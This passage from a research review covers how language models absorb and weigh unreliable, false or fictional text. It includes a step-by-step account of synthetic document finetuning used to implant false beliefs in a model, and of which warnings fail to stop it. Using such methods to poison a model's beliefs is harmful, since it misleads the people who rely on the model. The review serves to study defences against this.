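Training on more Wikipedia text had no effect by itself, perhaps because the original training data already included it. Lee and colleagues noted that training software cuts articles into pieces, so a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois" can be separated from the name that "he" refers to. The model then learns that somebody served as a senator, but not who. Putting the article's title in front of every sentence restored the connection.

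The second change was to train the model only on the later words in each sentence, because those words can make the sentence false. The opening "Samuel Witwer's father is", for example, cannot be false until more words follow. With both changes, named-entity error in a 530-billion-parameter model fell from 33.3% to 18.3%.

Part of the improvement may only reflect models staying close to the names in the article, which could raise their scores because Wikipedia was both the training text and the standard of truth. With a more cautious method of choosing words, the titles reduced the smaller model's named-entity error from 42.1% to 27.6%, but the share of continuations that the checker could confirm also fell, from 10.1% to 8.7%.

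The researchers also found that false opening sentences led to more errors than true ones, and the gap grew from 4 points in their smallest model to 7 in their largest. Larger models may be better at recognising and continuing an unreliable text. Adding reliable text at the end of training would not necessarily prevent this.

Research on offensive language supports the same conclusion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on chosen text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that prompts could still lead them to produce it. The paper suggests that the models may have memorised toxic text during pretraining, and that later training did not remove what they had learned.

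### The argument for keeping some bad text

A model that has never read an advertisement may take one for an ordinary description when a user pastes it into a conversation and asks about the lake it mentions. On this argument, a model needs examples of unreliable text to learn to tell it from reliable text. A small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built gives the argument some support, since one version, trained only on true examples, never developed a truth signal.

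The best-known experiment on the value of bad text concerns toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in varying amounts, up to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that no version suffered from having less of it.

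Their reasoning begins with how models store concepts. A network usually has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure this by the *entanglement* of a concept i,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that the concept shares its direction with another. In a tiny network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern started out more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell toward their average of about 0.8 as it became more common in the training data. If toxicity behaves similarly, a model that has read more toxic text will represent it more distinctly, and developers can suppress it without disturbing as much else.

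Probes on Olmo gave mild support for this idea. Across all the parts of the network tested, probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate in the version trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The difference was greater among the most accurate probes, which matter most for the next step.

That step was *activation steering*, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The researchers also tried *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They used an automatic toxicity rating to score the results on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and from RealToxicityPrompts. Lower is better in every column. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, which indicates how much the treatment damaged it.

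| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
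| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering or further training, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering or preference training, it became less toxic than the clean model at about the same loss. But on the second set of prompts, the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering were almost equally toxic, again at about the same loss. The 4chan text also helped very little with ordinary finetuning on example answers. When it made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

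It is uncertain whether this would work for truth. Toxicity is usually visible in the wording, so a model can easily form a distinct concept of it from examples. A false sentence about Lake Orra can have the same wording as a true one about another lake. Training on unreliable text would probably help a model recognise sales talk or satire, because these are registers. It would help the model recognise falsehood only if false sentences also differ from true ones in some other way the model can detect, such as contradicting other texts or appearing beside other false claims.

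Li and colleagues did not test truthfulness and left other features for future work. Even in their experiment, the bad text was harmful until a second intervention made use of it. A developer who kept unreliable text in the mixture would need a similar intervention for truthfulness, such as finetuning on true answers or labeling text by source and register.

### Rewriting web text in one style

Developers can also keep a page but change its wording. Some pretrain on web pages that a language model has rephrased in a clean, uniform style. This may remove the clues that a model needs to infer a text's register. A rewriter could turn the hotel's "the lake that never freezes!" into "Lake Orra is a lake that does not freeze in winter." The claim would read like an encyclopedia entry but be no better supported than before. If every text in the invented mixture opened like an encyclopedia entry,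 that opening would carry no information, and the chance of a true answer after it would fall from 84% back to 63%.

Some evidence suggests that rewriting makes claims sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes how language models changed a text when they paraphrased it repeatedly. In one medical report, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present" and later that they "are present". The possible finding became a definite one without a large change at any single step.

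The medical reports contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty or evidence per 100 words, such as *may*, *suggest* and *appear*, compared with 1.54 in a collection of statements about scientific findings. The paper suggests that the models therefore had more hedges to weaken in the medical text. If so, rewriting would do most harm to careful writing, where hedges show how strong the evidence is. Rewriting a web page once would presumably do less damage than repeated paraphrasing.

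*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewriting by language models also made human-written texts more alike in linguistic complexity. This happened whether the prompt asked for clarity, fluency or a more academic style, so a developer could not easily avoid it by changing the instructions. But complexity is only one feature of register, and texts can become more similar in complexity while keeping their hedges.

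Neither study trained a new model on the rewritten text, so any effect on what a model later states or absorbs is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by training one model on original web pages and another on rewritten versions of the same pages. They could then ask both models about claims that were hedged in the originals and count how often each model states them as settled fact.

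## What a model comes to believe from unreliable, false or fictional text

A chat model can usually name the potions teacher at Hogwarts, the school of magic in the *Harry Potter* novels. If someone asks how to enrol a child there, it explains that the school is fictional. The model knows the novels in detail but does not treat their events as real, even though few novels carry a warning that their contents are false. Yet researchers can make a model believe a false claim by finetuning it on ordinary-looking documents. If the claim is plausible, the model comes to believe it even when every document opens with a warning that the claim is false.

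At least three differences could explain this. The wording of a novel marks it as fiction throughout, whereas a warning takes up only a line or two. Other texts contradict the novel or leave its events out; for example, no history of Scotland mentions Hogwarts. People also discuss novels as novels, so a model reads many plain statements such as "Hogwarts is a fictional school."

### Invented events without a fictional frame

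A model trained on invented events written up as ordinary web pages gets none of this help. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o make up 100 events and list the people, places and other details of each. GPT-4o then turned the lists into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The prompts steered it away from fantasy and science fiction, so the wording gave little sign that the events were invented.

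The researchers finetuned base models from the Llama and Gemma families on 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. When invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the training text, the models seemed only to memorise them word for word. The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents. Accuracy rose even though the training text contained no questions, and it rose more in larger models. Training on bare lists of details helped least, although the model memorised most of them.

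Accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. The models had presumably learned what GPT-4o's inventions are typically like, much as the models that Zhou and colleagues tested could guess each other's answers about nonexistent concepts. The questions also cannot show absorption, because a model that treats Hogwarts as fictional would still do well in a *Harry Potter* quiz. Measuring absorption requires questions about the real world whose answers would change if the claim were true.

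### Learning which sources to trust

Novels might do little damage because models learn during training to take less from some sources than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed that this kind of learning is possible. In *implicit meta-learning*, a model learns from some of its training text how much to take from the rest, although the training was not designed to teach this.

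The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. They wrote definitions, each linking an alias to a person, and put a tag before each definition to represent its source. The tags were random six-character strings, so that the model would have no prior associations with them. The researchers then finetuned a small Pythia model (2.8 billion parameters) in two stages.

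| Stage | Tag | Definition | Question and answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently.

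When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those introduced with the reliable tag. They call the difference small but significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. During training, the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the unreliable ones less in its answers. This is roughly how a model would behave if it had learned the text of a novel without treating it as fact.

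Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy in the first stage. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect on what the model absorbed. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model that learned this way in pretraining would absorb a reliable newspaper's errors more readily than true claims from a source that is usually wrong.

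One result does not fit this pattern. The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen, and when asked directly for the names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers are unsure why. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but that would not explain why it did better with an unknown tag than with one that had always been reliable. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers merged the two stages.

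### Why a tag could change what a model learns

One possible mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise that loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. If training takes a small step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

ΔL(question) ≈ −η g(definition) · g(question),

where each g is a gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are perpendicular, the model learns to predict the definition and its answer stays as it was.

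Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions in models that had been through only the first stage. Gradients for new definitions aligned better with gradients for the matching questions when the definitions had the reliable tag. A second measure, the squared distance between the gradients, did not show the effect, possibly because the gradients also differed in length. The evidence supports the mechanism but does not explain why the first stage produces the alignment.

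The researchers also tested whether the model looks up a definition's source when it answers. They trained probes to predict, from the model's activations during questions, which tag had introduced the alias. The probes did no better than chance with the standard word order (tag, alias, name), but succeeded when the alias came before the tag (alias, tag, name). The order probably matters because the model learns to predict the tag from the alias only when the alias comes first.

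This suggests why discussion of a novel could affect a model's beliefs more than a notice at the top of the text. The sentence "Hogwarts is a fictional school" trains the model to predict, from the name, that Hogwarts is fictional. A notice comes before any mention of Hogwarts, so it doesn't train the model to recall the notice when Hogwarts comes up later. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test notices or novels, and their model treated the tags differently even without recalling them, so recall is not the only way a label can have some effect.

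The effect also appeared in several other models, including a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles and an image classifier. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and increased with size. The datasets were all artificial, and the models had no prior associations with the aliases, whereas a false claim about a familiar subject conflicts with what a model has already learned.

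### Implanting a false claim

*Believe It or Not* tests how well such claims can compete. Its main method is *synthetic document finetuning*, which has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model plans a range of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises about 40,000 of them.
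3. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They finetune a chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict this text as it would in pretraining, but without training it to predict the marker.

They implanted 24 claims in this way, one per model. They then measured each claim's *belief depth*, meaning how much it behaved like ordinary knowledge, by its generality, robustness and internal representation.

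To test generality, the researchers might ask a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) to write a program to control a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training contained something false and instructed it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either.

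Models usually treated the implanted claims as true. They used them in practical tasks, defended them in debate and repeated them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Reasoning for longer made almost no difference. A reasoning model from the Qwen family noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted figure, 450°F. When researchers put a false claim only in the prompt, models applied it in tasks but often gave it up under pressure.

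Plausibility made a large difference. The table's last column shows whether a probe trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

| Type of claim | Example | Could the probe tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| False version of an earlier event | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 cases out of 5 |
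| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Claims about later events are weak evidence of implanted beliefs, because the original model often already favoured the false version. The egregious claims were the least robust. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that relied on it. Whether that model "believes" the law depends on which test one thinks matters more.

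An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, which the models often abandoned when challenged, so this result does not show that a claim is deeply embedded in the model. The specialised probe's success does not prove that the models disbelieved the claims either, because the probe partly detected how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

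Models typically absorbed a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when answering took several steps of reasoning. Kirchenbauer and colleagues likewise got poor results from bare lists of facts. Seeing the same claim in an encyclopedia entry, a recipe and a news report probably leads a model to connect it with more of what it has learned.

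### Credible sources and warnings

*Believe It or Not* reports that models absorbed claims equally well from three versions of the documents that differed in their apparent source. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented but believable ones, and the third had every name and affiliation removed. If models had learned in pretraining to trust good sources, these changes should have affected how much they absorbed.

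Models absorbed the false content less on some tests when everyday language replaced technical language in the documents. This is the closest to a change of register, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. The effect was largest when a test showed the model detailed technical descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was real. A model trained on everyday wording may simply have found the false description less familiar.

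These results are compatible with implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on examples in which the tag predicted whether a definition would be useful. In the credibility edits, 40,000 documents all supported the same claim, and no better source disagreed with them. A model that slightly preferred good sources might still accept a claim repeated that often. The experiment shows that attributing the claim to a respectable source adds little under these conditions, but a fair test of whether a model trusts good sources more would have good and bad sources contradict each other.

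Explicit warnings weakened the models' belief only in the egregious claims, regardless of wording. In one version, every document began with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also identified the false parts. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings and recognised the text as false. The original Llama model also rated many documents without a warning as obviously machine-written, but still absorbed their claims, because training changes a model's weights whether or not the model would judge a document to be credible.

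### Training a model to pretend

One intervention did prevent the model from absorbing false claims. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations in which an assistant endorsed the false claim. Each conversation began with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that stated the claim, described it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training and tested the model as usual, it did not hold the false claim, whatever the claim's type.

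The complete effect required both the conversation format and the instruction. Conversations with only a warning still implanted the plausible claims. The instruction at the top of ordinary documents blocked the egregious claims and weakened the rest on the hardest test, but did not fully prevent absorption.

The paper's explanation is that telling a model to pretend puts it into role-play, so training changes the part of the model that plays the role and leaves its normal truthful behaviour alone. This explanation fits the persona hypothesis, which holds that a model represents different groups of speakers separately. It would also explain why warnings that a document is false fail, because a model can classify a document as false without adopting a character who believes it.

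The role-play explanation remains a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred it from the model's answers and did not trace which parts of the network had changed. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the claim, so a chat model, which readily follows instructions, could produce most of the expected answers from the prompt alone. Its loss would then be low from the start, and training would store little in the weights.

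Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar with their aliases. When they put each definition directly before its question, the model learned to use the definitions in the prompt, and implicit meta-learning did not occur. One weakness of the simpler explanation is that the longer warnings in *Believe It or Not* also summarised the false world but did not stop absorption. Perhaps the model needs both the information and an instruction to use it.

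The explanations predict different results for a prompt that tells the model to pretend but leaves out the claim. If role-play prevents absorption, the model should still not absorb the claim. If absorption is prevented by having the answers in the prompt, the model would now have to learn the claim from the conversations, and should absorb it. This experiment would also be closer to reading a novel, which doesn't begin with a summary of what the reader will learn.

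### Containing a claim by other means

Labeling finetuning documents as fictional fails in the same way as the warnings. In one set of tests from 2026, researchers put notices before and after each document saying it was fictional. After training, the models identified the relevant claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

Goggles is a small learned module that edits the gradients during finetuning instead of the text, so that the model learns a document's content together with a chosen attitude toward it, such as "this is fiction". Developers train the module once for a particular base model and attitude, then use it unchanged on new documents. With Goggles and no notices, models identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, and their scores on TruthfulQA and a test of science knowledge did not fall. The effect also persisted through later finetuning that pushed the model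 back toward the claims, while the effects of earlier methods did not.

A model's weights can therefore store both the content of a text and the fact that it is fictional, but ordinary training on labelled documents often does not produce this result. The 91% figure measures whether a model identifies claims as fictional. A model might do so and still rely on those claims when writing code or estimating a budget, so it would be useful to test a wider range of tasks. Developers would also have to decide which documents are fiction before using the module, which is hard for web text.

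In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many different false facts, with each document's fact in the tag at the top. They then tested the model by putting facts in the tag that were not in the training data.

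An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact and did not mention the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The training and test facts came from the same generator, which probably raised these rates. On false statements from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

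The beliefs were weaker than those from synthetic document finetuning on a single fact. The models were more likely to give way when a user disagreed, and they cited the prompt more often in practical tasks. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, followed the tagged fact about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of its apparent belief came from following the tag.

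Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the smaller model. They translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as *false* and *incorrect*. These were common when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but after finetuning they were no more common than for true facts. This suggests that the smaller model wasn't just repeating the false facts while still representing them as false, but the evidence is indirect, since a model could represent falsity in a form that the translation misses.

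Unlike in the other experiments, the model here learned a general rule for using the tag and read each test fact from the prompt. This matters for the puzzle because a model that knows *Harry Potter* must recall both the story and its fictional status from its weights.

### Two ways to learn the same text

In most of these experiments, training did not determine whether the model should apply a claim only where its label appears or everywhere. Suppose every document about Lake Orra begins with a notice that the document is false and then states that the lake never freezes. A model can predict these documents equally well by learning "the lake never freezes in documents with this notice" or "the lake never freezes".

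Text without the notice can distinguish the two versions of the model. In the invented example below, both versions give the claim a probability of 0.9 after the notice. Without the notice, the contained version gives it only 0.1, while the unrestricted version still gives it 0.9. The last column adds one text in twenty that has no notice and correctly says that the lake freezes.

| What the model learned | Average loss, labelled documents only | Average loss with 5% contrary text |
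|---|---|---|
| True only with the notice | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| True everywhere | 0.15 bits | 0.31 bits |

A model can learn to make the claim more probable in general, or only where the notice appears. A little text contradicting the claim is enough to make the second version fit the training data better. Without such text, training will probably produce whichever version needs the smaller change to the weights. That may be the general one, because the conditional one also requires a connection to the notice.

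Sutradhar and Roger provide the most direct support for this account. When they finetuned on tagged documents alone, belief leaked heavily into prompts without the tag, with a leakage rate of 0.56 even at the lowest learning rate. They then added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the original model's answers. These examples showed the model what to do when the tag was missing, and belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level at the same learning rate.

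The warnings in *Believe It or Not* came with no such examples. The researchers mixed in ordinary web pages, but few of those pages could have mentioned the implanted claim. Putting a marker at the top of each document about the claim made models much less likely to bring it up in unrelated conversations, because the web pages had no marker and did not discuss the claim. However, models still believed the claim in conversations without the marker.

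The account would also explain why models absorb egregious claims less strongly. A model has learned the inverse square law from many sources and uses it in many calculations, so replacing it everywhere requires larger changes than replacing a golfer's career decision. It may be easier for the model to treat the false claim as a peculiarity of the labelled documents. The researchers did find that the probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply they could implant it (r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests).

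Contrary text and discussion of the books therefore seem to be the better-supported explanations for why a model doesn't treat *Harry Potter* as fact. Pretraining data contains a lot of both, and a model that took Hogwarts to be real would predict them less well. But none of these experiments fairly tests the effect of a fictional frame. Their documents were mostly in sincere registers such as news and textbooks, with a notice attached, so the notice was contradicted by the style of the thousands of words around it. A novel's wording is consistent with its being fiction.

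A better experiment would implant the same claim through either short stories or news articles, with and without other texts that discuss the stories as fiction. If the model absorbed little of the claim from the stories alone, the fictional register itself would be limiting absorption.

### From finetuning to pretraining

Finetuning on one subject also has side effects that could exaggerate how much a model absorbs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such finetuning biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. *Believe It or Not* likewise reports that after plain synthetic document finetuning, the change in a model's activations encoded the implanted claim even on unrelated web pages.

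The implanted claim's prominence also showed in the model's behaviour. When the researchers mentioned recent finetuning on false information and asked the model to guess what it was, it sometimes named the implanted claim. It did so about as often when they described the information as true. The model seems to have been reporting what was prominent, without distinguishing true from false. Mixing in web pages and adding the marker greatly reduced this prominence but left most of the belief intact, so prominence does not fully explain absorption.

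Finetuning on a single false fact may even damage a model's ability to tell the real from the fictional. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to classify names as real or fictional, including real entities, famous inventions such as Hogwarts, and names they had just made up, such as the Ondari River. The original model did this well. Synthetic document finetuning on one fact destroyed much of this ability, while finetuning on many facts with the tag preserved most of it. Pretraining exposes a model to vast numbers of false statements and still leaves it able to tell Hogwarts from a real school, so it cannot be having the same effect as thousands of documents in a row about one falsehood.

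The proportions also differ greatly from those in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, half of the finetuning documents supported a single claim, and the model saw them after it had learned everything else. Even the 5% share that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for their 100 events is far larger than any one novel's share of pretraining. Pretraining also mixes text about a claim with text against it, which should make the model more likely to learn when the claim applies.

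Implicit meta-learning could be weaker or stronger in pretraining than in the experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw more of it in larger models but less with larger batches, the groups of texts a model processes before each update. Developers pretrain very large models with very large batches, so model size may strengthen the effect while batch size weakens it. Real sources also leave more varied clues than a six-character tag, and a model sees far more examples of whether their statements agree with other text.

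The finetuning results are probably most relevant to subjects that few other texts cover. If a hoax about Lake Orra spread across several thousand web pages and hardly anyone corrected it, little in the training data would teach a model to confine the claim to those pages, even if some of them carried a disclaimer. A single satirical article about the lake would also go uncontradicted, but the experiments usually needed far more text than that to implant a belief.

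## How trained models judge the sources and styles they are shown

Models also encounter unreliable text after training, when a user pastes in an article or a search tool fetches web pages. Many assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system adds relevant pages to the prompt and the model bases its answer on them. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it concerns default assertion, not absorption. Suppose a tourist asks whether Lake Orra freezes, and the search finds a page where a hydrological institute says it does and three forum posts where users say it doesn't. The model's answer can depend on who wrote each text, the style of the text and how many sources agree.

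### What a well-calibrated reader would do

A reader is well calibrated if the claims they are 80% sure of turn out to be true about 80% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, each independent source that supports an answer should change the odds on that answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r),

where r is how often the source is right about such questions. Suppose the institute is right 90% of the time and a forum post 60% of the time. The institute's word then multiplies the odds by 9, and a post multiplies them by only 1.5.

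If the institute's page favors the claim that the lake freezes by 9 to 1, and one post favors the opposite by 1.5 to 1, a reader with no earlier opinion should be 86% sure that the lake freezes, because 9 ÷ 1.5 gives odds of 6 to 1. Three such posts by people who each visited the lake should lower this to 73%, but if two of them copied the third, it should stay at 86%. After six posts by independent visitors, the reader should think the lake probably doesn't freeze.

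Style is reasonable evidence of an unknown source's reliability, because people who write carefully often check their facts carefully too. It should matter less once the reader knows the source's record, and a visible error should count against even a polished text.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether two older OpenAI models follow norms for how evidence should affect confidence. Irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged, but on science questions it lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence from 0.93 to 0.86 and GPT-3.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. Both models were more confident when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, as they should be. The reputable source did not always make them more accurate, but both versions of the evidence contained the correct answer, so there was little reason for accuracy to differ.

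### Who is speaking

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how much the type of source matters when everything else is equal. It used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in a pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Thirteen open models had to choose between them, first without sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

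The researchers measured how much attributing an answer to a source changed the probability a model gave it. For example, if a model gave one of two answers a 50% chance without sources, and 65% when that answer came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and government ranked first and newspapers second in the combined ranking. Newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers had more influence. A source's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

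We would expect this ranking if models had learned in pretraining which sources tend to be accurate. However, all the models had also been post-trained, which could have produced or strengthened the ranking. The invented facts had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether trusting government agencies made the models more accurate.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave the sources track records instead of titles. In each of their 500 scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One observer had been correct in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed. In separate prompts, they asked the model which observer had the better record.

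The table shows results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Every column of figures except the first gives percentage-point changes in the model's choices. "Independence" compares reports based on separate observations with reports based on a shared one. "Text order" is the effect of changing the order of the reports in the prompt, and its sign shows only the direction of the change.

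| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Swapped records | Independence | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

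All seven models could tell which observer had the better record, but they differed widely in whether they used this information. A well-calibrated reader who had to pick one answer would show a large effect. Always siding with the better observer would give an effect of 100 points, and choosing each answer as often as its probability warranted would give about 75, since one observer is right seven times in eight and the other half the time.

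Zhang and colleagues got some models to use the records without giving them new evidence. When they restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping records in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 to 26 points. It rose to 64 when they set the facts out as a structured record and added a rule for weighing evidence. The same changes barely affected how a smaller Qwen model used the records.

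Real publishers' names can also strongly affect how credible a model judges an article to be. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven models on images of web pages, using articles that gave the same facts but differed in signs of careful or careless reporting. The news brand or web domain could affect a model's credibility judgment more than these signs did. The author's name, an authority named in the text, and the page design mostly had no significant effect.

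### Whether other sources agree

Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn their models' preference for government sources. When two social media users supplied the same table, all 13 models favoured the users' version over the government's, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When a single user's table appeared twice, the shift was still 30 points. But when both users' names appeared above one copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many people supported it.

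A well-calibrated reader would ignore the second copy from the same user. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then finetuned a small Gemma model to give the same answers whether or not tables were repeated. Finetuning combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between a government source and an unnamed one. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source.

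Zhang and colleagues got a much better result from Qwen3.5-27B. Repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2 points, and having another speaker pass on the same report changed them by 6. When the other speaker's report came from a separate observation, it changed them by 59. This is close to how a careful reader would treat copies and independent witnesses. The better result could be due to the newer model or to the scenarios, which described where each report came from, unlike Schuster and colleagues' tables.

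Even a capable model's response to independence can depend on the setting. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to it in the test shown in the table, but its choices changed by 42 points in this simpler comparison.

Models may partly combine the different cues into one general signal. Researchers can test this with activation steering, the method that Li and colleagues used against toxicity. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) derived a separate steering direction for authoritative wording, source credibility, cited evidence and consensus in a Qwen and a Llama model. Steering with each direction made the models follow the prompt more closely, even when the prompt contained one of the other cues. All the tests used a simple task about colours, so the signal may be less general when models read ordinary text.

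### The style of the text

In 2024, evidence suggested that models paid little attention to style. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then recorded which answer it gave. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

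Wan and colleagues also had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, more information or a more objective tone had no effect or made a paragraph less convincing. Adding an opening statement that the text was about the question made a paragraph substantially more convincing, although this added no evidence. They concluded that models relied too heavily on relevance and largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility.

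Later studies have found much larger effects of style:

- *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI agents that search for information and write reports. They adopted false conclusions 61% of the time when the misleading material looked like an academic paper, 53% when it looked like a blog, 44% for a news article and 38% for a social media post. This gap was larger than the one between high-authority and low-authority sources (61% against 46%).
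- *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) added notes arguing for a wrong answer to one model's prompts. Assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 points compared with hedged wording, or 27 points when the note included a false explanation. Attributing the note to an authority added about 10 and 25 points.

These results contradict Wan and colleagues' finding about style but not their finding about relevance. In most of the later experiments, every source addresses the question directly, so differences in relevance can't affect the results. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and told the models to use only the information in the text, which may have made the models less likely to judge credibility. The models they tested are now old. An early Claude model wrote the edits, so clumsy rewriting could explain some of the negative effects.

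### Impossible statistics in a professional style

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether a professional style can make up for impossible content. Six models each had to produce a single estimate from workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting figures. In one chat, an investment team discusses a company's customer retention rate. An analyst says 49%, while the others say 85%, 82% and 80%.

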